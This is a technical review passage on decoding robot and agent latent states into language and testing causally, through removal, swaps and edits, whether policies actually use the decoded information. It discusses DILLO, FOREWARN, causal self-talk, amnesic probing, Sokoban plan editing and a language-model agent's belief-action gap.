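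The new system adds the option "none of the above" and uses a statistical method called conformal prediction to decide when the language model's confidence is high enough. The method uses 80 examples with known answers to set a probability threshold, so that the options above it include every correct one at least 85% of the time. If only one plan is above the threshold, the robot carries it out. If several options are, the robot asks the user what they meant. If only "none of the above" is above it, the robot asks a person to take over, and the policy learns from the correction. Asking about ambiguous requests added another 15 points.

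The 85% guarantee assumes that the descriptions are true. If a description says the cup will land in the left bin when it will actually miss, the language model may be well calibrated about the text and still choose a bad plan.

In this system, the world model's image decoder draws the predicted future, and Gemini 3 Flash, a general-purpose model, describes the images. These two steps replace the decoder that turned latents directly into text. Yuan and colleagues therefore don't need to train a decoder on hand-written annotations, but their descriptions can include only what is visible in the reconstructed images.

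### DILLO reads the policy's own latent state

FOREWARN's latent states belong to a world model that is separate from the policy. The policy has its own network for processing images, and FOREWARN never reads it. In *Describe-Then-Act*, Pappa, Romani and colleagues use the policy's own latent state instead and leave out the world model. Their system, DILLO, takes the latent state $z_t$ and the action chunk $a_{t:t+k}$, the next $k$ actions that the policy proposes. In their timing tests, a chunk covers 20 simulation steps. One linear layer converts the latent state into an input vector for a language model, and another does the same for the actions:

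$$X = [\text{task prompt}] \oplus P_z(z_t) \oplus P_a(a_{t:t+k})$$

where $\oplus$ means placing one input after another. DILLO then outputs a short description, for example that the gripper will move left and start to approach the ball, and a verdict of "positive" or "negative". A negative verdict means that the chunk would leave the robot stuck, move it erratically or take it closer to failure.

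A larger vision-language model, the teacher, writes the training texts. The code page, *DILLO* (Pappa, Romani and colleagues, 2026), identifies it as Qwen3-VL-30B. The teacher receives images from before, during and after the movement, the exact positions and orientations of the gripper and objects, and whether the movement led to success. DILLO has to produce the same text without any of this information, so it learns to predict what the teacher could observe.

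Training takes place in three stages:

1. The language model stays frozen, and only the two linear layers learn, by predicting the teacher's descriptions. This keeps the unfamiliar vectors from disrupting the language model before they mean anything to it.
2. The language model also adapts, through low-rank updates like those in FOREWARN, and continues to learn from the descriptions.
3. The verdict is added. The loss becomes $L_{\text{description}} + \lambda L_{\text{verdict}}$, where $\lambda$ sets how much the verdict counts.

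To collect enough bad movements, Pappa and colleagues also recorded earlier versions of each policy, even though these may encode the same scene differently. Versions that succeeded about 20% of the time produced erratic movements, those at 50% produced near misses, and those at 80% produced mostly good movements with an occasional subtle failure. They also added random noise to the observations of capable policies, which gave the policies an inaccurate picture of the scene and made them drift off course.

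While the robot is running, the policy proposes five action chunks and DILLO rates all of them at once. The robot carries out one that DILLO rates positive. If DILLO rates all five negative, the robot still carries out one to avoid stopping, so DILLO can't always prevent a movement it has rated negative.

### Results with DILLO

Pappa and colleagues tested DILLO on two collections of simulated manipulation tasks, MetaWorld and LIBERO, with language models of 1 billion and 4 billion parameters. For each model, the table gives the robot's success rate and the accuracy of the verdicts, in per cent:

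| Task or group of tasks | Policy alone | 1B: success | 1B: verdicts | 4B: success | 4B: verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soccer | 65 | 75 | 82.7 | 80 | 87.4 |
| Sweep-Into | 80 | 90 | 97.7 | 85 | 92.1 |
| Drawer-Open | 75 | 70 | 80.6 | 90 | 94.7 |
| LIBERO-Goal | 86 | 87.5 | 80 | 89 | 87.5 |
| LIBERO-Object | 82 | 86.5 | 79.8 | 88 | 81.2 |
| LIBERO-Spatial | 70 | 76 | 77.8 | 73 | 86.7 |
| LIBERO-10 | 64 | 71.5 | 88.6 | 74 | 92.5 |
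| LIBERO-90 | 71.4 | 68.6 | 86.9 | 70.5 | 85.7 |

The paper's headline figures combine the best results in this table. The average gain of 9.3 points uses the better model on each row and excludes LIBERO-90, where both models made the policy slightly worse. Across all eight rows, the average gain is 7.0 points with the 4B model and 4.0 with the 1B model. The verdict accuracy of 91.4% is the 4B model's average on the first three rows, compared with 88.5% on all eight. The time of 0.26 seconds per decision is for the 1B model, while the 4B model takes 0.38 seconds.

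The largest gain is 15 points, on Soccer and Drawer-Open. With 20 episodes per task, that is only three more successes on each. Each LIBERO row covers several tasks, so chance affects it less, and the 10-point gain on LIBERO-10 is probably better evidence than the 15-point gain on Soccer.

On LIBERO-90, a set of 90 tasks, Pappa and colleagues varied how readily DILLO rejects a chunk. Moderate rejection improved success by 1.7% overall and by 17.5% on tasks where the policy alone succeeded less than 70% of the time. Stricter rejection reduced success by 4.4% because it discarded too many good movements. A filter can help most where the policy often fails, but it can do harm where the policy is already reliable.

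A simple calculation shows why selection can work at all. Let $p$ be the share of good chunks among the policy's proposals, $\alpha$ the probability that DILLO accepts a good one, and $\beta$ the probability that it rejects a bad one. The share of good chunks among those it accepts is

$$\frac{p\,\alpha}{p\,\alpha + (1-p)(1-\beta)}$$

With $p = 0.7$ and $\alpha = \beta = 0.9$, this is 95%. But the improvement depends on the five proposed chunks differing. If the policy's estimate of the ball's position is wrong, all five may make the robot reach for the wrong place, and the verdicts can't help because there is no good chunk to choose.

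Ten researchers with a background in robotics and computer vision also judged 120 episodes. On LIBERO, DILLO agreed with the reference verdicts 72.1% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the human majority. Pappa and colleagues take this to mean that DILLO is a more reliable safety signal than people looking at the images. However, the reference verdicts come from the teacher that DILLO was trained to imitate, so DILLO could agree with them more often than people do while repeating the teacher's mistakes. The ten researchers rated the accuracy of DILLO's descriptions at 3.62 out of 5 on average.

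DILLO is about 14 times as fast as FOREWARN. FOREWARN takes 3.7 seconds to choose a plan, of which its world model takes 0.1 seconds, writing the six descriptions takes 1.3 and comparing them takes 2.3. Most of the speed-up therefore probably comes from using a much smaller language model and judging each plan by itself instead of comparing descriptions. Pappa and colleagues credit the speed-up to avoiding visual simulation, but FOREWARN doesn't generate any images when it chooses a plan. Leaving out the world model mainly saves training effort.

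### The latent sufficiency hypothesis

Pappa and colleagues draw a general conclusion from DILLO's accuracy. They propose that a policy's latent state contains about as much information about what will happen next as the images of what actually happens:

$$I(z_t;\, y) \approx I(o_t, \dots, o_{t+k};\, y)$$

Here $o_t, \dots, o_{t+k}$ are the observations from now until the end of the action chunk, and $y$ is the outcome (the description and the verdict). They call this the latent sufficiency hypothesis. They argue that a policy can't succeed without tracking shapes, distances and contacts, and that these also determine whether a movement will work.

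Taken literally, the equation can't be right, because it leaves out the actions. When DILLO compares five chunks, the latent state is the same for all of them. Any difference between their verdicts has to come from the actions. If the latent state alone determined the outcome, all five chunks would have the same outcome and there would be nothing to choose between. Elsewhere in the paper, Pappa and colleagues describe the claim more carefully, as being about the latent state combined with the planned actions. The information in that combination has two parts:

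$$I(z_t, a;\, y) = I(a;\, y) + I(z_t;\, y \mid a)$$

The first part is what can be inferred from the actions alone, and the second is what the latent state adds. DILLO's accuracy reflects both parts together and doesn't show how large either one is.

The first part could be large. The policy computes its actions from the latent state, so the actions contain some information about the situation. A chunk that closes the gripper and lifts it suggests that an object is between the fingers, and one that moves back and forth suggests that the policy is not making progress. A language model given only the task and the actions might write "the gripper closes and lifts the cup" and be right fairly often.

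The obvious way to find out would be to train one version of DILLO without the latent state and another without the actions, but Pappa and colleagues don't report doing either. Their ablations (tests that remove part of a system) trained DILLO on verdicts alone, skipped the first two training stages, or replaced the language model with a small network that received the latent state, the actions and the teacher's verdicts. The full system chose actions more effectively and consistently than these versions. This suggests that learning to describe outcomes helps the model judge them, though Pappa and colleagues note that it doesn't prove language is necessary. The result also contrasts with FOREWARN, where a small classifier did just as well on the original requests.

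The paper's other evidence for the hypothesis is a comparison of DILLO's descriptions with those of language models that received the current observation. DILLO usually did better, although on Sweep-Into the 4B model without any training scored 0.69 for the directions of movement in its text, and DILLO scored 0.55. But the other models had no access to the planned actions or the teacher's style, so their lower scores don't show that the latent state is more informative than the observation. The policy computes the latent state from the observation, so at most the latent state can present the same information in a form that is easier to use. A fair comparison would train the same language model on the same descriptions and actions, with the observation in place of the latent state.

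One result seems to contradict the limit just described. On Drawer-Open, DILLO's 4B version scored 0.71, while a model of the same size that also received the observation recorded after the movement scored 0.61. Pappa and colleagues conclude that the latent state is a better basis for prediction. A simpler explanation is that the other model had only three examples to learn from. It scored higher than DILLO on the remaining seven rows.

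### An outer filter leaves the policy as it was

If these tests showed that the latent state adds a great deal, DILLO's success would be evidence that the policy's latent state contains information about the outcomes of its actions. It would not show that the policy uses that information, because DILLO reads the latent state with a separately trained language model that has far more capacity than the policy.

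Choosing between plans doesn't settle the matter either. The robot from the beginning is about to wipe a table with a glass on it. Its latent state encodes the glass, but its policy ignores it, so half of the wipes it proposes would knock the glass over and half happen to miss it. A decoder outputs "the cloth pushes the glass off the table" for the first kind, and a filter rejects them. The robot now reliably avoids the glass. If someone changed the text, its behaviour would change too. Yet the policy still proposes the same wipes as before, and without the filter it would hit the glass half the time. The text affects the robot's behaviour from outside the policy:

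$$a^{1}, \dots, a^{N} \sim \pi(\cdot \mid z), \qquad a^{*} = \text{choose}\big(T(z, a^{1}), \dots, T(z, a^{N})\big)$$

where $T$ is the description of a plan and $a^{*}$ the plan the robot carries out. Changing $T$ can change the choice, but it has no effect on $\pi$. To learn whether the policy uses the position of the glass, researchers have to change that information inside $z$ and watch what the policy proposes.

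A filter is most useful when the policy doesn't use all the information in its latent state. A policy that did would seldom propose a movement that could be identified as a mistake from that state, so the filter would have little to reject. DILLO's gains therefore suggest that the policies leave some information unused, although the language model may also be predicting consequences that the policies cannot compute.

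DILLO may not use the text to filter actions. The code page describes a separate output for the verdict, and the language model that produces it has direct access to the latent state and the actions. The verdict could therefore be right when the description is wrong, or the reverse. Researchers could test whether the verdict depends on the description by replacing the description with one from another chunk and seeing whether the verdict changes. In FOREWARN, the second step receives only the sentences, so it has to rely on them.

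A filter can also choose only among the plans that the policy proposes. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied robot policies in *Encoded but Not in Control* that mostly reached for a familiar object when asked for a different one, even though linear probes could read the requested object from the policies' internal states. A filter that compared each plan with the request could reject the wrong reaches, but it would help only if at least one plan reached for the right object.

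## Testing whether the policy uses what the decoder reports

To find out whether a policy uses a fact, researchers have to change that fact in the latent state and see whether the agent acts differently. Real latent states are complicated, so it helps to start with an agent simple enough to write down in full.

### An agent that remembers two facts

This agent walks along a corridor, passes a coloured key, catches sight of a door on one side, and then reaches a junction from which it can see neither. Its memory consists of two numbers. The number $c$ gives the key's colour, $+1$ for red and $-1$ for blue, and $d$ gives the door's side, $+1$ for left and $-1$ for right. At the junction, the agent turns left with probability

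$$\pi(\text{left} \mid c, d) = \frac{9^{d}}{1 + 9^{d}}$$

This is 0.9 when the door is on the left and 0.1 when it is on the right. The colour has no effect because $c$ doesn't appear in the formula.

A linear decoder can read both numbers without error. It would also pass all the controls for guesswork, because both facts really are in the memory. Only changing one number at a time reveals the difference between them:

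| Memory | Decoder's output | Probability of turning left | Change in the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red, left | "the key was red and the door is on my left" | 0.9 | |
| Blue, left | "the key was blue and the door is on my left" | 0.9 | 0 bits |
| Red, right | "the key was red and the door is on my right" | 0.1 | 2.5 bits |

The last column gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original policy and the changed one. For the door's side it is

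$$0.9 \log_2 \frac{0.9}{0.1} + 0.1 \log_2 \frac{0.1}{0.9} = 0.8 \log_2 9 \approx 2.5$$

A policy can also depend on facts that the decoder never reports. Suppose an agent walks to a door only when its key has the same colour. Changing either colour in its memory will change what it does, but a linear decoder can't tell whether the two match. And if the annotations contain no word for lava, the decoder's sentences won't mention it, even if the policy always turns away from it. One of Das and colleagues' agents explored well although their decoder could name almost none of the shapes in the room, so the agent probably explored using information that was missing from the decoder's answers.

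### Changing the sentence instead of the state

Editing the decoder's sentence would be easier than editing the agent's latent state. In *Explainability Via Causal Self-Talk*, Roy, Kim and Rabinowitz (2022) explain why this can't work with an ordinary decoder, and they train agents for which it does work. They call a decoder correlationally faithful to the extent that the agent's behaviour is consistent with the decoder's output, and causally faithful to the extent that replacing the output $z$ with a different one $z'$ makes the agent's behaviour consistent with $z'$.

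For an agent with latent state $m_t$, an ordinary decoder fits in like this:

$$m_{t+1} = f(x_{t+1}, m_t), \qquad \pi_t = h(m_t), \qquad z_t \sim g(m_t)$$

The output $z_t$ appears in neither the update nor the policy, so replacing "the door is on my left" with "the door is on my right" can't affect any action. This edit therefore can't test whether the policy uses the door's side. In the two-fact agent, editing $d$ reverses the agent's preference, even though editing the sentence has no effect.

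An obvious fix is to feed the sentence back to the agent along with the next image, so that $m_{t+1} = f([x_{t+1}, z_t], m_t)$. But the sentence only repeats information that is already in $m_t$, so training gives the update no reason to depend on it. Roy and colleagues therefore sometimes replace the agent's memory with an earlier one during training:

$$m_{t+1}^{(t \leftarrow t')} = f([x_{t+1}, z_t],\, m_{t'}), \qquad t' < t$$

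With the newer memories gone, the agent can do well only by using the sentence. This method is called causal self-talk because the agent in effect sends a message to an earlier version of itself. In one variant, the agent has to earn reward after losing its memory. In another, it has to recover the policy it would have followed with its memory intact, and in a third, reconstruct the lost memory.

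The test task, DaxDucks, is set in a simulated house with a middle room and four outer rooms. Each outer room contains an identical-looking duck. Each duck has one of four tags, such as "dax" or "gavagai", which the agent can read only by entering the room and facing the duck. An instruction names a tag, and the agent earns a reward if the duck it touches has that tag. It then starts again in the middle room with a new instruction. The tags stay where they are 90% of the time and are shuffled otherwise, so an agent that remembers them will do better. The decoder learned from the true locations to output either a list of all four tags and their rooms or a sentence about the requested tag.

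To measure correlational faithfulness, Roy and colleagues checked how much probability the output gave to the room that the agent visited next. For causal faithfulness, they inserted a message at the start of each trial that placed the requested tag in a random room, then counted how often the agent went there. An agent that ignored the message would go there about a quarter of the time. They report the values only in charts, based on 5 to 10 training runs per method. All the agents collected similar rewards, and correlational faithfulness was about the same for every kind of decoder. On causal faithfulness, the ordinary decoder could do no better than chance, because the agent doesn't receive its output. Feeding that output back to the agent improved causal faithfulness only slightly, while all three forms of self-talk improved it greatly when the message was a list.

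The effects were weaker with sentences. Training for reward worked best, imitating the original policy worked moderately well, and reconstructing the memory either disrupted learning or had no effect. Roy and colleagues suggest that sentences did worse because each covered only one tag.

However, inserting a message always meant resetting the agent's memory to its state at the start of the episode. The results therefore show that the agent follows a message when it remembers nothing else, but not how much it depends on the message in normal operation, when its memory contains the same information. Roy and colleagues acknowledge the need for the reset and propose training with more recent memories instead. The method also changes the agent, so it can't show what an existing, frozen agent uses. Researchers have four tests for frozen agents, listed below in order of strength, meaning how specific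 a prediction each one makes about the agent's behaviour.

### Agreement between text and action

In the weakest test, which requires only recordings, researchers compare the decoder's text with what the agent does next, as in the test of correlational faithfulness. If the two agree, the text helps predict the agent's behaviour. If they often disagree, the text may be wrong, or the policy may not use the information.

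Agreement can mislead whenever two facts tend to occur together. Suppose that in 95% of the corridors, red keys lie before left-hand doors and blue keys before right-hand ones. When the decoder outputs "the key was red", the agent turns left with probability

$$0.95 \times 0.9 + 0.05 \times 0.1 = 0.86$$

A researcher could easily mistake a correlation with the door's position for evidence that red keys make the agent turn left. Comparing only episodes with the door on the same side would correct the mistake, but the researcher would have to know that the door matters. DILLO's sufficiency claim has a similar problem because it relies on accurate descriptions of what a robot will do next, which don't show what information the robot's policy used.

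### Removing the information

If a policy uses a fact, deleting that fact from the latent state should change the agent's behaviour. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, developed this test for language models. They train a linear classifier to predict the property, then remove the directions that the classifier relies on. For a single direction $v$ of length 1, this is

$$s' = s - (s \cdot v)\,v$$

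They then train a new classifier on what remains, remove its directions too, and repeat until no linear classifier does better than always guessing the most common value. In the two-fact agent, removing the side sets $d$ to 0. The agent then turns left with probability 0.5 instead of 0.9, a change of about 0.5 bits. Removing the colour has no effect if the two facts are independent.

Their experiments used BERT, a language model that predicts words in a sentence. In the main experiment the word to be predicted was visible in the input, and BERT was right about 94% of the time. The table gives BERT's accuracy after the removal of each property. As a control, Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of randomly chosen directions:

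| Property | Most common value | Probe | Directions removed | BERT after removal | BERT after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 59.3% | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Type of named entity | 86.1% | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Part of speech | 31.8% | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Grammatical relation | 11.4% | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |

A probe could detect where phrases start far better than chance, but removing this information didn't hurt BERT's predictions at all. Removing part-of-speech information took out 264 directions and lowered accuracy by 32 points. Removing 264 random directions lowered it by less than 5, so most of the drop can't be due to the number of directions lost. The result for grammatical relations is much less clear, because removing them took out 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's vectors, and losing any 738 destroys nearly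 everything. Across all six properties tested, the probe's accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removing the property hurt BERT's predictions.

Whether a network uses a property can also depend on the situation. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word BERT had to predict, its accuracy was 57.7%. Removing information about where phrases end lowered this to 56.2%, slightly more than random removal did. The average can also hide large differences. In the same setting, removing part-of-speech information reduced accuracy on conjunctions from 78% to 4%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%. For an agent, this means testing a fact in situations where it should matter, since which side the door is on may have no effect in the corridor but a large one at the junction.

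A change in behaviour after removal shows that the policy depends on something in the removed directions, but that may not be the fact in question. In the corridors where colour and side match 95% of the time, the first colour classifier can rely on $c$ alone. After $c$ is removed, the next classifier can still predict the colour from $d$ with 95% accuracy, so the procedure removes $d$ too. The agent then starts to turn at random, which makes it appear that the policy had used the colour.

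Neither of Elazar and colleagues' controls would reveal this mistake in a larger memory. Removing two random directions out of several hundred would do little. The other control restores the property's true value to the network and retrains the later layers, on the reasoning that full recovery means little else was lost. But with the colour restored, the retrained policy could infer the side correctly 95% of the time and recover most of its performance. The safest remedy is to fit the classifiers on episodes where colour and side are independent.

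If nothing changes after removal, the policy may still use the fact, because the latent state may contain a copy in a form that linear classifiers can't read. Elazar and colleagues found signs of this in BERT. After they removed part-of-speech information from one of the first seven layers, new probes on later layers were only about 6 to 13 points less accurate than usual. They stress that their method removes only linear information. They also argue that a network can't use a property that a probe predicts no better than chance, but this holds only if the probe is at least as powerful as the rest of the network. For example, a policy can use whether a key fits a door even when a linear probe predicts it no better than chance.

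### Swapping latent states between matched episodes

Removing a fact from the latent state leaves the agent in a condition that may never otherwise occur, such as having no information about which side the door is on. A swap instead uses values from real episodes. Researchers run two episodes that differ in only one fact, such as whether the key is red or blue. They record the latent state at the junction in both, then put the state from one episode into the other.

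Swapping the whole latent state will make the agent act as it did in the other episode, if the policy has no other input. The test therefore depends on how closely the two episodes match apart from the key's colour. If the agent had also walked more slowly past the blue key, the two states would differ in timing as well as colour, and either difference could explain a change in behaviour.

A more selective version swaps only the part of the state along a direction $v$ that a decoder or probe has identified. With $s_A$ and $s_B$ for the two states:

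$$s_A' = s_A - (s_A \cdot v)\,v + (s_B \cdot v)\,v$$

*Reading the Room* (2026) uses such a swap on a small version of the third Dreamer, trained on simple control tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart. A probe uses the recurrent state to estimate how often the world model's predictions have recently been far off, which the paper calls confusion. The experiments subtract the probe's direction from the state, add more of it, or replace the state's value along it with that of another real state. They then compare the effect with that of 50 random directions.

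The paper also measures how much an edit changes the probe's output several steps later. This matters in a recurrent agent because a new image may undo the edit. In the example with the key, an edit to the agent's memory of the key may not last if the key is still in view, since the next image will correct it. The immediate change in the probe's output is not evidence of anything, because subtracting the probe's own direction is bound to change that output. A later change shows that the information persists in the memory, but researchers still have to measure the agent's actions to find out whether the policy uses it.

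A partial swap that moves the agent's behaviour towards that of the other episode is better evidence than a change after removal, because the direction of the change was predicted. But redundant copies can again hide an effect. Suppose the two-fact agent stored the door's side three times and its policy followed the majority. Swapping one copy would leave two unchanged, and the agent would still turn left with probability 0.9. A partial swap can also create combinations that never occur, such as a memory of a door on the right together with a current view of it on the left. The agent's response to such a state may be a poor guide to its normal behaviour.

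### Editing along the decoder's direction

The strongest of these tests sets the fact to a chosen value and predicts a specific action. If a linear probe has a weight vector $w_k$ for "the door is on my right", researchers add it to the latent state with some strength $\alpha$:

$$s' = s + \alpha\, w_k$$

If the agent then turns right, and random vectors of the same length don't have this effect, the policy very probably uses something that the probe's direction captures. Editing is also the test most likely to push the latent state outside its normal range. In the two-fact agent, setting $d$ to 5 makes the agent turn left with probability 0.99998, a probability it never reaches otherwise. In a real network, such a value could cause behaviour unrelated to doors. An edit that is too small may have no effect, so researchers have to try several strengths.

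Correlated facts are a problem here too. If red keys usually come with left-hand doors, a probe for colour will often put some of its weight on $d$. Adding its "red" vector then also changes the encoded door side, and the agent turns left. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) accordingly requires edits to leave unrelated information mostly intact. For recurrent world models, it also requires that a single edit start the intended sequence of later states, and that the result differ from what happens with no edit, a random edit or an edit towards the wrong target.

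A text decoder has no ready-made vector for each fact, but its gradient can supply one. If $y$ is the current sentence and $y'$ the desired one, the direction

$$\nabla_s \big[\log p_\psi(y' \mid s) - \log p_\psi(y \mid s)\big]$$

is the one in which a small change most increases the probability of $y'$ relative to $y$. For large decoders, this is risky. Neural networks often have directions in which a tiny change alters the output without changing anything a person would consider relevant. The edit might turn "left" into "right" in the text while leaving the agent's information about the door intact. It is therefore worth checking the edited state with a second, separately trained decoder. If that decoder still outputs "left", then the agent's failure to turn right tells us nothing.

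### Changing the plans of a Sokoban agent

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) reports the clearest success with a recurrent agent. The agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which it has to push four boxes onto four targets on an eight-by-eight grid. It can't pull boxes, so a single wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The agent has three recurrent layers, each with 32 numbers for every square of the board, and it updates them three times before each move. It has no separate world model. It sees the whole board as symbols, so unlike most agents in the earlier examples, it doesn't have to interpret pixels or remember what is out of view.

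For each square, Bush and colleagues looked for the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either answer could be "never". The labels record what the agent went on to do in that episode, which may differ from the correct move.

A linear probe with only 160 parameters read one layer's 32 numbers for each square. Such probes did far better than similar probes that read the board itself. Their outputs for all the squares form a map of arrows, which usually trace connected routes from the boxes to the targets. A template could easily turn the arrows into sentences such as "I will push this box to the right".

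The arrows might still have been a by-product that the policy ignored. To test this, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares on the short route, and the vector for the appropriate direction to the square where the long route begins. They repeated the short-route edit at every step, but the long-route edit only until the agent had stepped onto that square or, when the edit concerned a box, had pushed the box off it. An edit counted as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

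There were 200 levels in which the agent had to take a different path and 200 in which it had to push a box along a different route. Each set consisted of 25 designs in eight rotated or mirrored versions. The success rates, averaged over five trained probes and five random ones with vectors of similar length, were:

| Layer edited | Agent's path, trained probes | Agent's path, random probes | Box's route, trained probes | Box's route, random probes |
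|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The trained vectors worked better than the random ones in every case, most clearly in the third layer. For the agent's path, though, the random vectors' success rates varied between probes with a standard deviation of 33 to 38 points, so some of them must have worked quite often. Perhaps any strong disturbance on the short route can make the agent avoid it. The comparison with random vectors makes the 56% success rate for the box's route in the first layer much less convincing.

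Bush and colleagues also decoded the agent's plan after the edits. In the examples they show, the arrows followed the long route, although the edit had marked only its first square. This suggests that the agent's own computation had extended the plan. As expected, success rates fell when the edits were too weak or too strong. Leaving out the "never" vectors also lowered success rates, much more for edits to the agent's path than for edits to the box's route.

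A further experiment helps rule out that the edits merely disturb the agent, since a random disturbance is much more likely to make an agent worse than to make it solve a puzzle. In 200 other levels, the tempting first push blocks the only corridor to another box. The agent normally fails all of these levels, but it solves most of them if it first has to stand still for a few steps, which gives it more time to compute. Bush and colleagues got the agent to solve levels without the extra time by adding the vector for stepping into the corridor or for pushing the box out of the way.

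Even here, the results varied by layer. In the second layer, the vector for the agent's step was very effective, while the vector for the box's push did no better than a random one. If the researchers had tested only the push vector in that layer, they might have concluded that the agent didn't use its plans for the boxes.

### Beliefs and actions in language-model agents

Interventions worked much less well in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The agent is gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI language model, which has to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a nine-by-nine grid world. At every step it receives the whole grid as text and is told whether it has the key, so it doesn't need to remember anything between moves. It receives no information about earlier steps, and it writes out its reasoning before naming a move. Its latent states are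 activations spread over many words of text instead of a single recurrent vector. The set-up follows *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which used a fully visible grid partly because such agents did badly when they could see only part of it. Arghal and colleagues had found the agent's moves "broadly consistent" with the rough maps that probes decoded from its activations.

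Okcu and colleagues turned this kind of agreement into a number. Probes estimate a belief $b$, a probability for each possible state of the grid. A second model, fitted to the agent's moves, estimates how much the agent values each state that a move could lead to. With $V(s,a)$ for the value of the state that follows move $a$ in state $s$, the belief-action gap is

$$R = \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b}\,[V(s,a')] - \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b}\,[V(s,a_t)]$$

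A large gap means that a different move would have been much better, given the decoded belief and the agent's own estimated values. Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap fell from 0.467 before the model's reasoning to 0.268 after it, but the decoded beliefs became less accurate. In grid states that the probes had not been trained on, they identified the agent's exact cell 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% after. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning made the agent's moves more consistent with its beliefs without making those beliefs more precise.

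The gap can also shrink because the decoded belief has become more spread out. Suppose the belief assigns 80% probability to a state where going left is worth 1 and going right is worth 0, and 20% to a state where the values are reversed. An agent that goes right has a gap of $0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6$. If the belief changes to 50% each, the gap is 0 whichever way the agent goes. The decoded beliefs became more spread out after reasoning, so this may explain some of the improvement. The estimated values are also uncertain. In new states, the value model correctly predicted 29.2% of the agent's moves before reasoning and 45.2% after, compared with 25% for guessing among four moves.

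Okcu and colleagues then changed the written reasoning, which had a strong effect on the agent's choice of move. When they added the claim that the agent's second choice was correct, the agent switched to it in every case where it had given its eventual move a probability below 0.7, and in 62.5% of cases where that probability was at least 0.95. Adding a neutral sentence changed the preferred move only 9.6% of the time.

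Editing the activations had very little effect. The edits covered the last 12 or fewer tokens of the reasoning, where a probe could predict quite well how strongly the agent favoured one move over the others. Adding a direction associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, as often as adding a random direction did. Replacing a small part of the activations with those from another decision never produced the intended move, and replacing all of them produced it in at most 20.8% of cases.

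As Okcu and colleagues note, this doesn't show that the agent ignores the information in those activations. Even replacing everything in the window usually failed to change the move, which probably depends heavily on information outside the window. A transformer can attend to the rest of the reasoning, which still supported the original choice. Also, the probe predicted how settled the agent's choice was, while the edits were meant to change the choice itself. A probe can read how settled a choice is from a latent state even when editing that state is a poor way to change the choice.

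In three other cases in the paper, the model walked into a wall after correctly reporting, when asked separately, that the way was blocked. Three examples can't show how common this is, but they do show that an agent may not act on a correct report, even one from its own network.

### Criteria for a world model that a network uses

*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) proposes definitions that consider both whether a world model can be decoded from a network and whether the network uses it. Here, "world model" means the network's simplified internal picture of the current situation, whether or not the network can predict what happens next. For a robot vacuum cleaner, it could be the robot's position on a floor plan.

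They divide the network into two parts. One computes the latent state $Z$ from the input $X$, and the other, $f_2$, computes the output $Y$ from $Z$. The latent state contains a world model $M$ if a simple function $g$, for example a linear one, can read $M$ from $Z$. Three further conditions rule out uninteresting cases:

- The model is learned if no equally simple function can read $M$ directly from the input.
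- It is emergent if no equally simple function can read $M$ from the output, so that the task didn't force the network to represent it.
- It is causal if $M$ determines some aspect of the output, or $h(f_2(Z)) = \varphi(g(Z))$, where $h$ picks out that aspect and $\varphi$ computes it from $M$ alone. If $M$ determines the whole output, the model is causally complete.

They introduce the causal condition with a two-part latent state, in which one part contains the world model and the output depends only on the other. The two-fact agent has the same structure. Its memory of the colour is emergent, because nobody could read it from the agent's turning probabilities, but it is not causal. Its memory of the side is causally complete but not emergent, because a turning probability of 0.9 or 0.1 immediately reveals the side. Emergence is therefore a condition for being interesting, and a fact can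 matter a great deal to a policy without being emergent.

If colour and side always matched, the colour would predict the turning probability perfectly, and the equation for causality would hold for every state the agent reached, even if the policy ignored colour. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg recommend testing the equation on latent states that no input produces, which requires intervening. But a network is most likely to behave unusually in these states, so testing there brings back the problem of edits that go too far.

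If the arrows that Bush and colleagues decoded count as a model in this sense, the Sokoban agent meets the three conditions fairly well. Probes on the board itself did much worse, one can't read a plan for 64 squares from the probabilities of a single move, and edits to the plan changed what the agent did. The experiments don't show that the plan alone determines every move, which causal completeness would require.
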